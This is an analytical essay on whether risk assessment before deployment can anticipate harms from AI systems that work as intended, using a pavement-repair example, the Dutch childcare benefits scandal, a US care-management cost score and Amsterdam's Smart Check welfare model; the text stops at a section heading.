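# Can risk assessment before deployment anticipate the harms of AI systems that work as intended?

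## What a risk assessment before deployment is, and which harms are in question

A risk assessment before deployment, or ex-ante risk assessment, is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and how severe that harm is, and what would reduce it. The practice is much older than AI. Engineers at nuclear plants estimate the odds of each chain of events that could end in a damaged reactor core, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) traces the rise of such methods to the Apollo space programme. Some laws now require similar assessments for AI. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before some high-risk uses. Large AI companies have also written their own procedures.

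Risk assessments before deployment most obviously target systems that break. Harms are harder to assess when a system does what its builders specified and meets its accuracy targets, but still leaves people worse off after a year or two. This can happen because people change their behaviour around the system, because its outputs shape the data it later learns from, or because another system acts on those outputs. Experts disagree about whether anyone can anticipate such harms at launch. If nobody can, a law that relies on an assessment written before deployment has a weak basis for addressing them.

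### How an assessment goes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI with over 100 expert contributors, divides risk management into four kinds of work: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the process, which includes deciding who is responsible for what. Standards use different terms, but the assessment itself usually has six steps. In an invented example, a city wants an AI tool to rank residents' reports of damaged pavements so that repair crews go to the urgent ones first.

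1. Describe the system and its purpose. The assessor has to decide where the system ends. Is it the ranking model alone, or the model plus the clerk who can override it and the crews who follow the list? The software firm (the "provider", in EU terms) knows the model, and the city (the "deployer") knows the streets.
2. List the people it could affect and the ways they could come to harm. Some of them never touch the tool, such as the pedestrian who trips. Assessors consult experts and residents, work from standard lists of risk types, or map step by step how a harm could come about. Some harms are injuries or financial losses. Others are fundamental-rights harms, meaning interference with a legally protected right such as equal treatment, whether or not it costs anyone money. (Companies often also count organisational risk, their own possible losses, which is a different thing.)
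3. Rate each harm for likelihood and severity.
4. Choose safeguards.
5. Judge the residual risk, which is whatever remains once the safeguards are in place.
6. Decide whether to launch, launch with limits, redesign or stop.

Assessors usually use a rating matrix for the third step. In the simplest kind, the assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

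| Likelihood in the first year | Minor harm (1) | Serious harm (2) | Grave harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (3) | 3, medium: an outage delays repairs by a day | 6, high | 9, high |
| Possible (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high: the tool ranks a dangerous hole low and someone is badly hurt |
| Rare (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium: the same accident, once a clerk reads every report that mentions a fall |

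The clerk is the safeguard and lowers the accident's score from 6 to 3, which is the residual risk. The scores are only ranks, so a 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3, and the multiplication is mostly a convention.

The matrix uses the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, consider this definition too simple for AI and borrow a more detailed one from disaster research, which splits risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly it would hurt those it reaches). A volcano on an empty island is a large hazard with almost no exposure. Their example of the opposite case is the recommender system, the software that picks what a person sees next on a platform. Its hazard looks small beside that of a medical or military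 system, but it reaches practically every user, so an assessor who considers only the harm from a single bad recommendation will rate its risk as low.

In the last step, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for checking that decision before release.

### The harm that has no row

A third harm in the pavement example is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data from which it later learns. Residents of one district notice that their reports are ranked at the bottom of the list, and some stop filing. The city retrains the tool every few months on past reports. Because the new data show less damage in that district, the tool ranks it lower, and more residents stop filing. An assessor who rates this harm as serious, a 2, would score it 2 (low) if it is rare and 6 (high) if it is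 likely. The tool has never run anywhere, so the assessor can't tell from the city's files which likelihood to use.

In the strict sense, someone faces a risk when they know the possible outcomes and can estimate the odds, and uncertainty when they lack the odds or the list of outcomes is incomplete. The pavement accident is close to a risk in this sense, since cities have records of falls. The silent district is a case of uncertainty, and it is on the list only because someone happened to think of it.

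Wisakanto and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Where there is no history, they would have assessors estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down every assumption so that others can see which guess the result depends on. They also sort AI risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. One category, "unknown knowns", covers risks that come from blind spots in the assessment method and surface only once the system is in use. A team that tests only ranking accuracy would miss the silent district, though many people who work with neighbourhoods could have described it.

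Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar writing on what he calls algorithmic black swans, argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss harms that look improbable or are hard to quantify. In the risk matrix, a harm with no likelihood estimate is then treated as "rare" by default.

A pilot, a limited trial on real cases before full use, is the natural way to get the missing numbers. Zanotti and colleagues recommend starting with few users for this reason, but they note that a small, controlled trial, while making it easy to spot problems and intervene, gives little evidence about effects at the scale of a society. A larger trial is more realistic but exposes more people to harm. Some risks may appear only with extensive use, in which case they would not show up in any pilot of a tolerable size. The pavement city could run its tool for six weeks and learn a good deal about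 missed holes, but nothing about retraining, because the first retraining would not have happened yet.

### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, into three categories by how the harm arises. They say the categories can overlap and do not cover every risk. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a system to do damage, as when a fraudster clones a voice. In malfunction, the system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks, as they use the term, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Their two examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's capacity to form their own views and act on them. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

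The harms in question belong mostly with the systemic risks, but they do not match that category exactly. The 2026 survey covers only general-purpose AI, and it leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included. A scoring tool in one city's benefits office is neither general-purpose nor society-wide, but it can still do harm in the same way, through ordinary use, without being abused or malfunctioning. That mechanism matters more than scale for the question of foresight.

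The usual safeguards are designed for events that somebody can intercept. Developers of general-purpose AI rely on "defence-inddepth", several layers of protection arranged so that one catches what another lets through. Bengio and colleagues note that this mainly addresses accidents, malfunction and malicious use, and may do less for systemic risks. A filter can block a request for malware, but when residents slowly stop reporting potholes, there is no single output to block. Bengio and colleagues also find that companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

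### What counts as working

A correctly functioning system meets its specification and its accuracy targets, so any harm it causes is not due to a malfunction. A serious objection to basing an inquiry on this idea is that many harmful systems do not function at all.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." They open with Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, which falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. From a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they drew 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the failures into four groups. Some systems attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Some have engineering faults, such as Idaho's formula for disability assistance, which rested on historical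 records so bad that the state had to discard two-thirds of them. Some fail after deployment, when conditions or users differ from what anyone planned for. And some never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Raji and colleagues think that both critics and promoters of AI overlook these failures. In their view, people who worry about runaway feedback loops or badly chosen objectives assume that the industry can get a system to carry out a clearly stated objective.

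The 283 cases cannot be used to estimate what share of harmful systems malfunction, because the list includes only systems that malfunctioned. Some of the paper's scepticism is also dated. It treated fears about realistic machine-written text as hype, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited an experiment in which people mistook a language model's text for a human's 77% of the time. Still, better technology cannot make a system succeed at a task that is impossible in principle. Official risk lists have also accepted the objection. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the 2026 survey, reprinted the taxonomy under malfunctions and warned that some functionality problems may appear only in real-world use, and that even an informative test beforehand would have missed them.

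Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a system to work. Raji and colleagues find fault with three definitions of functionality. "Fit for its intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible. "Performs as the vendor claims" lets the vendor choose an easy claim. "Meets stakeholders' expectations" could include any ethical complaint. Their own taxonomy is broad and counts both designs that were wrong for the task and uses that the designers did not anticipate as failures. Under the narrower definition above, a system that accurately meets a badly chosen goal is functioning correctly.

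The narrow definition is more useful for the question of foresight because it separates two kinds of fault that are detected differently before launch. An ordinary accuracy test can reveal that a system misses its own targets, so an assessor who let such a system through was careless or never looked. The same test won't reveal that the targets themselves are wrong, so someone has to question them. Each case needs checking before it is classified, because a system that its owners describe as working may in fact miss its own targets, as those in the Michigan group did.

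### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave the standard statement of the timing problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted from his book in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it. In the pavement example, the city could switch off the tool over a weekend, but it would need longer to rehire the inspectors it let go when the tool arrived.

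Collingridge did not treat the dilemma as a law of nature, which would make assessment before deployment almost pointless. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, most of which is about what to do. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that mistakes are easy to detect and reverse. He also wanted to keep several technical options open and preferred many small units to a few very large ones. By their account, he thought people may be able to avoid big mistakes without operational knowledge of the technology at hand, because knowledge about a class of similar decisions can be enough. That last point matters a lot for AI. Before anyone had experience with the pavement tool, cities already had long experience with services that go to whoever complains.

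### Can anyone read the harm off the system?

A more radical argument is that the difficulty comes from the kind of thing being assessed, so more experience will not remove it. Hugo Roger Paz, an engineering academic in Argentina, gives the fullest version in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system has many parts, but an expert can take it apart and predict what it will do. In a complex adaptive system, the parts respond to each other and to whatever anyone does to them, so small causes can have large effects, effects can arrive late, and some changes cannot be undone. Paz argues that AI in use is always part of such a system, together with firms, officials, users and the regulations themselves. Its harms are emergent, meaning that they come from the interactions and can occur even if no single component is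 defective. On this view, an assessor who lists the properties of the AI system is examining the wrong thing. Firms also respond to the listing by redesigning or splitting up products to stay below a risk category. Paz concludes that the failure of risk-based regulation "is not primarily epistemic. It is ontological", so better data and finer categories would not repair it.

The premises are plausible, and the pavement loop is a small example of them, but the conclusion is stronger than they support. First, the line between complicated and complex is hard to apply. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025), gives a tax code and a hospital's scheduling algorithm as examples of systems that are merely complicated, and so predictable. Yet taxpayers adapt to tax codes all the time, and hospital staff surely work around their schedules. If those two count as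 predictable, it is not clear which AI systems don't. Second, Paz's own remedy is a form of foresight, though a broader one than filling in a matrix. He proposes mapping the feedback loops and incentives and simulating how people will respond before a policy takes effect, though he does not claim that this yields exhaustive prediction.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, starts from similar premises but reaches a more modest position. It also argues that harms come from people, organisations and technology acting together, and gives Hurricane Katrina as an example. Nearly 1,400 people died, and the response centred on the broken levee, with a new flood control system costing $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had contributed to the deaths, and a better levee doesn't fix those.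 The essay concludes that assessors should study the whole arrangement and bring in outsiders who know it. It also borrows a standard from the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse", the predictable ways drivers will mistreat a car even if the manual forbids them. On this view, assessors can foresee many harms only if they look beyond the model to the people and organisations around it.

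The opposing reply is that many harms later called unforeseeable had in fact been described in advance. People easily confuse unintended harms with unanticipated ones, especially if they were in charge at the time. The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes of case studies on technologies that turned out to be harmful, including leaded petrol, tobacco and DDT. In many of these cases, someone had warned of the harm, and companies or officials ignored the warning. PreventionWeb, a UN site on disaster risk, notes in its summary that five of the case studies show the benefit of responding quickly.

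The report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* is good evidence that a warning can exist and go unused, but almost no evidence of how often harms come with a warning. Holdrege, in a review with the same title, quotes the report's description of its material as "instances where early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken". A collection chosen that way will contain a warning in every chapter, leave out the harms that nobody predicted, and be a poor guide to how many warnings proved false.

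### Four questions

Neither the argument that foresight must fail nor the record of foresight that people ignored shows what happens with AI systems that work as intended. Case studies can, if we ask the same questions about each case. The first of the two European volumes, published in 2001, took roughly this approach. According to Envirotech Online's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, its case studies identified when the early warnings came and analysed how people used them or failed to.

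A harm should count as anticipated only if someone identified beforehand who would suffer and how. A general remark that "the system may be biased" should not count, because with enough of these remarks on file, every harm looks foreseen. It also matters who gave the warning, since a critic's article does little to protect the public if the assessor never read it.

Some harms can be measured before deployment, either by a different calculation on data the organization already has or by a pilot. Others cannot be measured until the system has been in use for months, so an assessment can only list what to monitor.

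When an assessment warns of a harm, the people in charge may act on the warning by changing the design, narrowing the use or cancelling the project. They may also write the harm down, rate it low and carry on.

Post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence about a system after its release, is supposed to detect harms. Journalists, courts, outside researchers or the people harmed may discover them instead, and this may take years.

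The answers call for different remedies. If someone identified a measurable harm and the people in charge dismissed it, the forecast was sound and the fault lies with those who had the power to act on it. If people could identify a harm but not yet measure it, the remedy is pilots, monitoring and an easy way to reverse the deployment. Paz's argument depends on a third kind of case, in which competent people examined the whole arrangement carefully and still did not identify the harm.

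## Risk scores built around money: Dutch childcare benefits and US care management

Two risk scores are a good place to start because investigators later examined the records behind them closely. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used one to choose which applications for childcare benefits its staff should check. In the United States, hospitals and insurers used the other to choose which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. Money was central to both. The Dutch benefits office wanted to stop overpaying, and the American developer trained its software to predict medical bills.

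### What the Dutch model scored

The Dutch state refunds part of the cost of childcare to parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the refund ranges from 33.3% for high-income families to up to 96% for low-income families. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays in advance, calculates the exact amount later and reclaims any overpayment.

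The office used a simple filter before it had a model. Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy, describes a rule that selected everyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year. It was nicknamed "hot/hor", short for "high benefit, high risk". The office borrowed the idea from the part of the tax authority that deals with sales tax.

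When applied to childcare, the rule selects poor people. Take two families that each spend €21,000 a year on childcare. The poorer family, reimbursed at 96%, receives €20,160 and lands in the high-risk group. The richer family, reimbursed at 33.3%, receives €6,993 and does not. It would have to spend more than €60,000 to be selected. The rule doesn't mention income, and it is a sensible measure of how much the state could lose on one file. But according to figures the office gave an advisory committee in 2019, 82.3% of families in the highest-risk group had an income below €20,000, compared with 7.3% of the others.

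The 2013 risk classification model was more elaborate. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed account of it. The office trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. Every month, staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. During the check, the office could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents.

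One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher risk scores. Foreigners living lawfully in the Netherlands can also claim the benefit, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality discriminatory. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty rejected this argument. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

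Dropping it would not by itself have removed information about origin from the model. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number. If the number was issued long after the person's birth, the person probably immigrated. The number's age was therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what someone wants to know.

Nobody can say how accurate the model was, so it is not a clear example of a system that worked as intended. The office chose the indicators from its staff's experience and did not test them statistically before using them. Deloitte, the consultancy that helped to build the model, noted in a 2016 presentation that the office wasn't retraining it regularly and that staff did not understand what the scores meant. The inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had behaved, because the ministry's files contained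 neither the model nor its results. The case is still useful because the worst of the harm did not depend on the model making mistakes.

### From a selection to a debt

The model moved some families to the front of the queue for a check, and did so more often when the applicant was not a Dutch citizen. That is a fundamental-rights harm even if nothing comes of the check. Being selected could also leave a family without its payment for a time. Officials' decisions and the rules caused the other harms.

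According to Amnesty International, the official who then reviewed the file could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the fees, was enough for the office to reclaim all the benefits it had paid and stop future ones. If a parent with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to pay back more than €3,000 in total, the office automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". It did this without looking into the case, to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments.

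Suppose the poorer of the two families above had paid €100 too little towards its own share of the fees. Its real childcare costs would then have been €20,900 and its proper refund €20,064, so the state would have overpaid by €96. Under the all-or-nothing practice, the family would have owed the whole €20,160, or 210 times the overpayment. If the official had also labelled the parent a fraudster, the money would have been due at once. The richer family would have owed €6,993 for the same €100 shortfall.

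Many parents lost their jobs or ran up debts, and some lost their homes because they couldn't pay the rent or the mortgage. Amnesty also reports illness, divorces and broken families.

This is indirect harm, meaning harm done by a larger process that acts on a system's output. A more accurate model would not have protected these families, because a missing signature is an error, and a model better at finding such errors would have sent more parents into debt. If officials had responded to a high score by phoning the parent to ask for the signature, the same model could have saved people a lot of trouble. That use would have been close to the model's official purpose. The office's director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model was there to catch errors early, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year.

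Officials also used the score for things it did not measure. The score estimated the chance that an application was incorrect, but the Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the office confused this with the chance of fraud. Staff attached scores to reports of suspected abuse that they sent to the teams investigating organised fraud, and used scores to pick addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. By early 2018, the office had also agreed to supply two indicators based on its scores to SyRI, a separate government system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court struck down in 2020. An assessor who looked only at the childcare application form and the monthly list of 100 files would have missed these uses.

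The model was only partly to blame for the affair, though, and Amnesty itself calls it a small but important part. Officials did much of the selection manually. For instance, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, using only a database query to find them. The first large repayment demands date from 2008 to 2010, several years before the model existed. Without the model, the office would still have had the €20,000 filter and the same rules for reclaiming money. Nobody knows how many families ended up in debt only because of a model score, and it is probably impossible to find out.

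### What the benefits office already knew

Those demands came early enough that the harmful part of the arrangement was already visible when the model was introduced. A parliamentary paper from the 2005–06 session, which the Tweede Kamer inquiry quotes, warned that paying first and checking later could put vulnerable groups in financial difficulty. In June 2009, a member of the office's management team wrote that people failed to report changes on time because the rules were complicated and they didn't know them. A memo that August found few signs of structural fraud but many individual cases.

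These warnings count as anticipation because they described who would suffer and how. They concern the repayment process, since nobody had yet thought of the model. But an assessor in 2013 could have used the office's own files to find out what had happened to the parents it had already picked out, without having to predict anything about machine learning. This is the sort of knowledge about similar decisions that Collingridge had in mind.

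No such assessment took place. On 16 April 2013, the office's managers decided to develop the model further as a pilot. Five days later, a television programme showed how a gang had used people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, which caused a political uproar. On 25 April, the tax authority's leadership decided to speed up the work. Staff and consultants developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April, over the long weekend of the new king's coronation. They wrote no functional design and carried out no data protection impact assessment, which Deloitte assumed was the office's job.

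Paul Veringmeier, who led the enforcement team, told the inquiry that people are judging the launch by today's standards and that nobody at the time thought in terms of such assessments. That is a fair point about the paperwork, which became routine only later, but a weaker defence of the launch as a whole. By his own account, the office discussed whether it could lawfully reuse data people had supplied to get a benefit, so it was able to ask legal questions about the model. It had also planned a pilot, but then gave itself four days.

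More warnings came while the model was running. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies wrote that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the office for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began inquiries after a tip in April 2017. In July, the tax authority assured it in writing that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. Almost two years later, the benefits director admitted that the tax authority's written answers had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

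Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few politicians brought the scandal to the wider public in 2018 by continuing to ask questions. No monitoring by the office revealed it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is mainly about Amsterdam's later attempt at a fairer screening tool, Smart Check, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000.

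### A cost score for patients with complex illnesses

In the American case, the software did very well at the task its developer gave it, and there was no bad faith or fraud investigation. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

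In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies keep their algorithms secret, but these researchers had the input data, the scores and the patients' outcomes. Their main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

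The researchers compared the scores with the cost of each patient's care in the year in question and with how ill the patient was. They measured illness by counting active chronic conditions and by looking at laboratory results such as blood sugar. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were more ill. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

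The developer had trained the software to predict cost as a proxy for medical need. The choice was defensible, since sick people do cost more, every insurer has the data, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. But spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment people can't get is by definition cheaper. The hospital's averages show roughly how large the gap was. Black patients cost $8,442 a year and had 1.9 active conditions, or around $4,400 per condition, while White patients cost $7,540 and had 1.2, or around $6,300 per condition. Black patients also went to the emergency room more often and had fewer ordinary doctor's appointments.

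### How an accurate score misranks need

An invented example with four patients illustrates the mechanism. Two have good access to care, and their treatment costs $2,500 per condition. The other two live far from a clinic and skip appointments, so their treatment costs $1,800 per condition. The software predicts every bill to the dollar, and the programme has three places.

| Patient | Access to care | Conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Place by cost | Place by need |
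|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Good | 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Cora | Poor | 5 | $9,000 | $9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Good | 3 | $7,500 | $7,500 | Yes | No |
| Dan | Poor | 4 | $7,200 | $7,200 | No | Yes |

Ben gets the last place ahead of Dan, who is sicker. The predictions have no errors for either group and already rank patients perfectly by cost, so better data on past bills or a more powerful model would change nothing. The ranking also disadvantages Cora, which is easy to overlook because she gets a place. She has the most conditions but comes second to Ana, so she would miss out if the hospital cut the programme to one place.

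Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating swaps like the one between Ben and Dan. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, exchanged the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulated swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

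The 46.5% is best read as a measure of how badly the cost score ranked people by illness, because the simulation uses each patient's actual health, which no software has in advance. The simulation also relies on a count of diagnosed conditions, which is itself a proxy for health. People who rarely see a doctor have unrecorded illnesses, so the count may well understate how ill patients with poor access to care are. The main figures come from one hospital, although the researchers stress that the software was typical of the industry.

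### Predicting something else

The fault lay in the choice of what to predict, so Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. These results are a more realistic guide than the simulation to what a hospital could achieve, and the share still nearly doubled.

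The researchers also contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

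Changing one variable made the score rank patients more fairly by illness, which is an impressive result. It would take a trial of the care programme to find out whether the patients who moved up the list became healthier. The researchers studied the tool only after it was in use across the country, when Black patients had already been missing out on the programme for years.

### What an assessor could have found before launch

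An assessor who asked about financial loss would probably have approved both systems. The Dutch office could lose money by overpaying, and the model was meant to reduce that risk. Company risk registers are full of organisational risks like this one. But an assessment of this kind would have counted the harm to families as a gain. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had to show that its data-driven methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. The €20,160 that a family owed over a €100 mistake would have counted as income in that calculation. In the American case, a financial assessor would have seen that the software directed an expensive programme towards expensive patients, but no bill would have shown the care that Dan never received.

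Accuracy tests would have done little better. In the Dutch case, flagging a file with a missing signature would count as a correct prediction, so the families who suffered most from the all-or-nothing rule could have improved the model's results. A competent statistical test might have exposed some useless indicators, which would have been worthwhile, but it would not have shown what the office did with a correct prediction. In the American case, the software could pass an accuracy test for the whole population and for Black and White patients separately.

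A simple check for racial balance would have misled the hospital. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and about 18% of those in the programme, so an assessor might have concluded that the software favoured them. The 18% share looks low only when compared with how ill they were.

An assessor who asked about the people affected could have measured both harms before launch, at least in part, without a pilot. For the Dutch model, the assessor could have asked what happens when it selects a parent who has made a small mistake. The office had all the data needed to run the filters over the previous year's files and list, by income and nationality, whom they picked and what each family would owe under the existing rules. It could not have calculated the evictions and divorces, but parents and debt counsellors could have described them. For the American software, the assessor could have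 asked whether two people with the same score are equally ill. The hospital had the diagnoses and laboratory results to check this before it enrolled any patients.

Kusner and Loftus suggest a way to arrive at such questions without already knowing the answer. They recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what, including factors missing from the data. Anyone who draws an arrow from illness to medical spending has to consider what else affects spending, and access to care is an obvious candidate. Kusner and Loftus also recommend working with the people an algorithm is likely to affect, who are more likely to know about obstacles to care, such as a long trip to the clinic.

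An assessor can ask of almost any scoring system whether the thing it predicts is the thing we care about, and what people will do with the result. Neither question requires guessing what will go wrong. Hindsight does make these two questions easier to pick out now than in 2013, when an assessor could have thought of many others.

The type of assessment would also have mattered. The data protection assessment that the Dutch office skipped might well have caught the citizenship indicator, since such assessments are meant to find unlawful uses of personal data. If the office had then removed the indicator and launched, the selection would have been less discriminatory, but the repayment rules would have been just as ruinous. Whether an assessment would have covered those rules depends largely on whether the assessor treated the model as the whole system or as the first step in a longer process.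 On paper, the model only sorted files for a human to decide, and the EU AI Act has an exemption for some systems that perform preparatory tasks.

The two harms also differed in who could repair them. In the American case, the developer could change the prediction target. The Dutch team that built the model had no such variable to adjust, because the all-or-nothing approach had grown out of legislation and years of official practice. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found that the administrative courts had gone along with the authorities despite knowing of harrowing cases. An assessor who worked out in April 2013 what the rules would do to selected families could have recommended delaying the model, or sending its results to people who would help parents correct their forms. But to stop the debts, someone would have had to persuade the tax authority, and perhaps parliament, to change the rules.

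## Amsterdam's screening of welfare applications

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about the childcare benefits affair when it built its own screening model, Smart Check. It worked on the project from 2019 to 2023 and ran almost every check that specialists in responsible AI recommend. A live pilot then revealed biases that the earlier tests had not predicted, and the city cancelled the project. Smart Check therefore challenges the case for assessment more than the childcare model does, because nobody had assessed the childcare model.

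Much of what outsiders know about the screening system comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by a group of investigative journalists. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier audit of this kind. The method required some trust, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce all of its own earlier figures, though the differences were too small to change the findings.

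### The model and its training data

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payment may be delayed. The Pulitzer Center story cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. So the team, unlike the childcare model's builders, counted a needless investigation as a harm from the beginning.

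The city chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model scores each feature of an application separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each feature contributed to the total. But Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, point out that the statistics behind each feature's score are still a black box. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged any application with a total above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". The final version did not use gender, nationality or age, and the team avoided likely proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes.

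The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, city staff had labelled the cases as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. Second, the data covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

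### Approval from the experts, objections from the claimants

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of Smart Check, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. Under the safeguards it describes, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff also received training and instructions so that they would not simply trust the model.

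The human rights assessment follows a Dutch government template for identifying how an algorithm could affect people's rights. Meuwese and colleagues note that such templates set out a procedure for mapping these effects but leave officials to decide whether the effects are acceptable. The researchers found Amsterdam more careful than Rotterdam, which had used a less explainable model with over 60 features. However, they could not find out why Amsterdam wanted to use machine learning or why it had not considered simpler rules.

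The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did raise that sort of question. City staff presented the plan to the Council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council objected to using year of birth as a sign of risk, to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control. In its letter, the Council put the share of fraudulent applications at only around 3% and called the algorithm "disproportionate".

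The team removed age and some other variables and continued. This was a real concession, but it addressed only the part of the objection that changing the model's inputs could fix.

### Four measures of fairness

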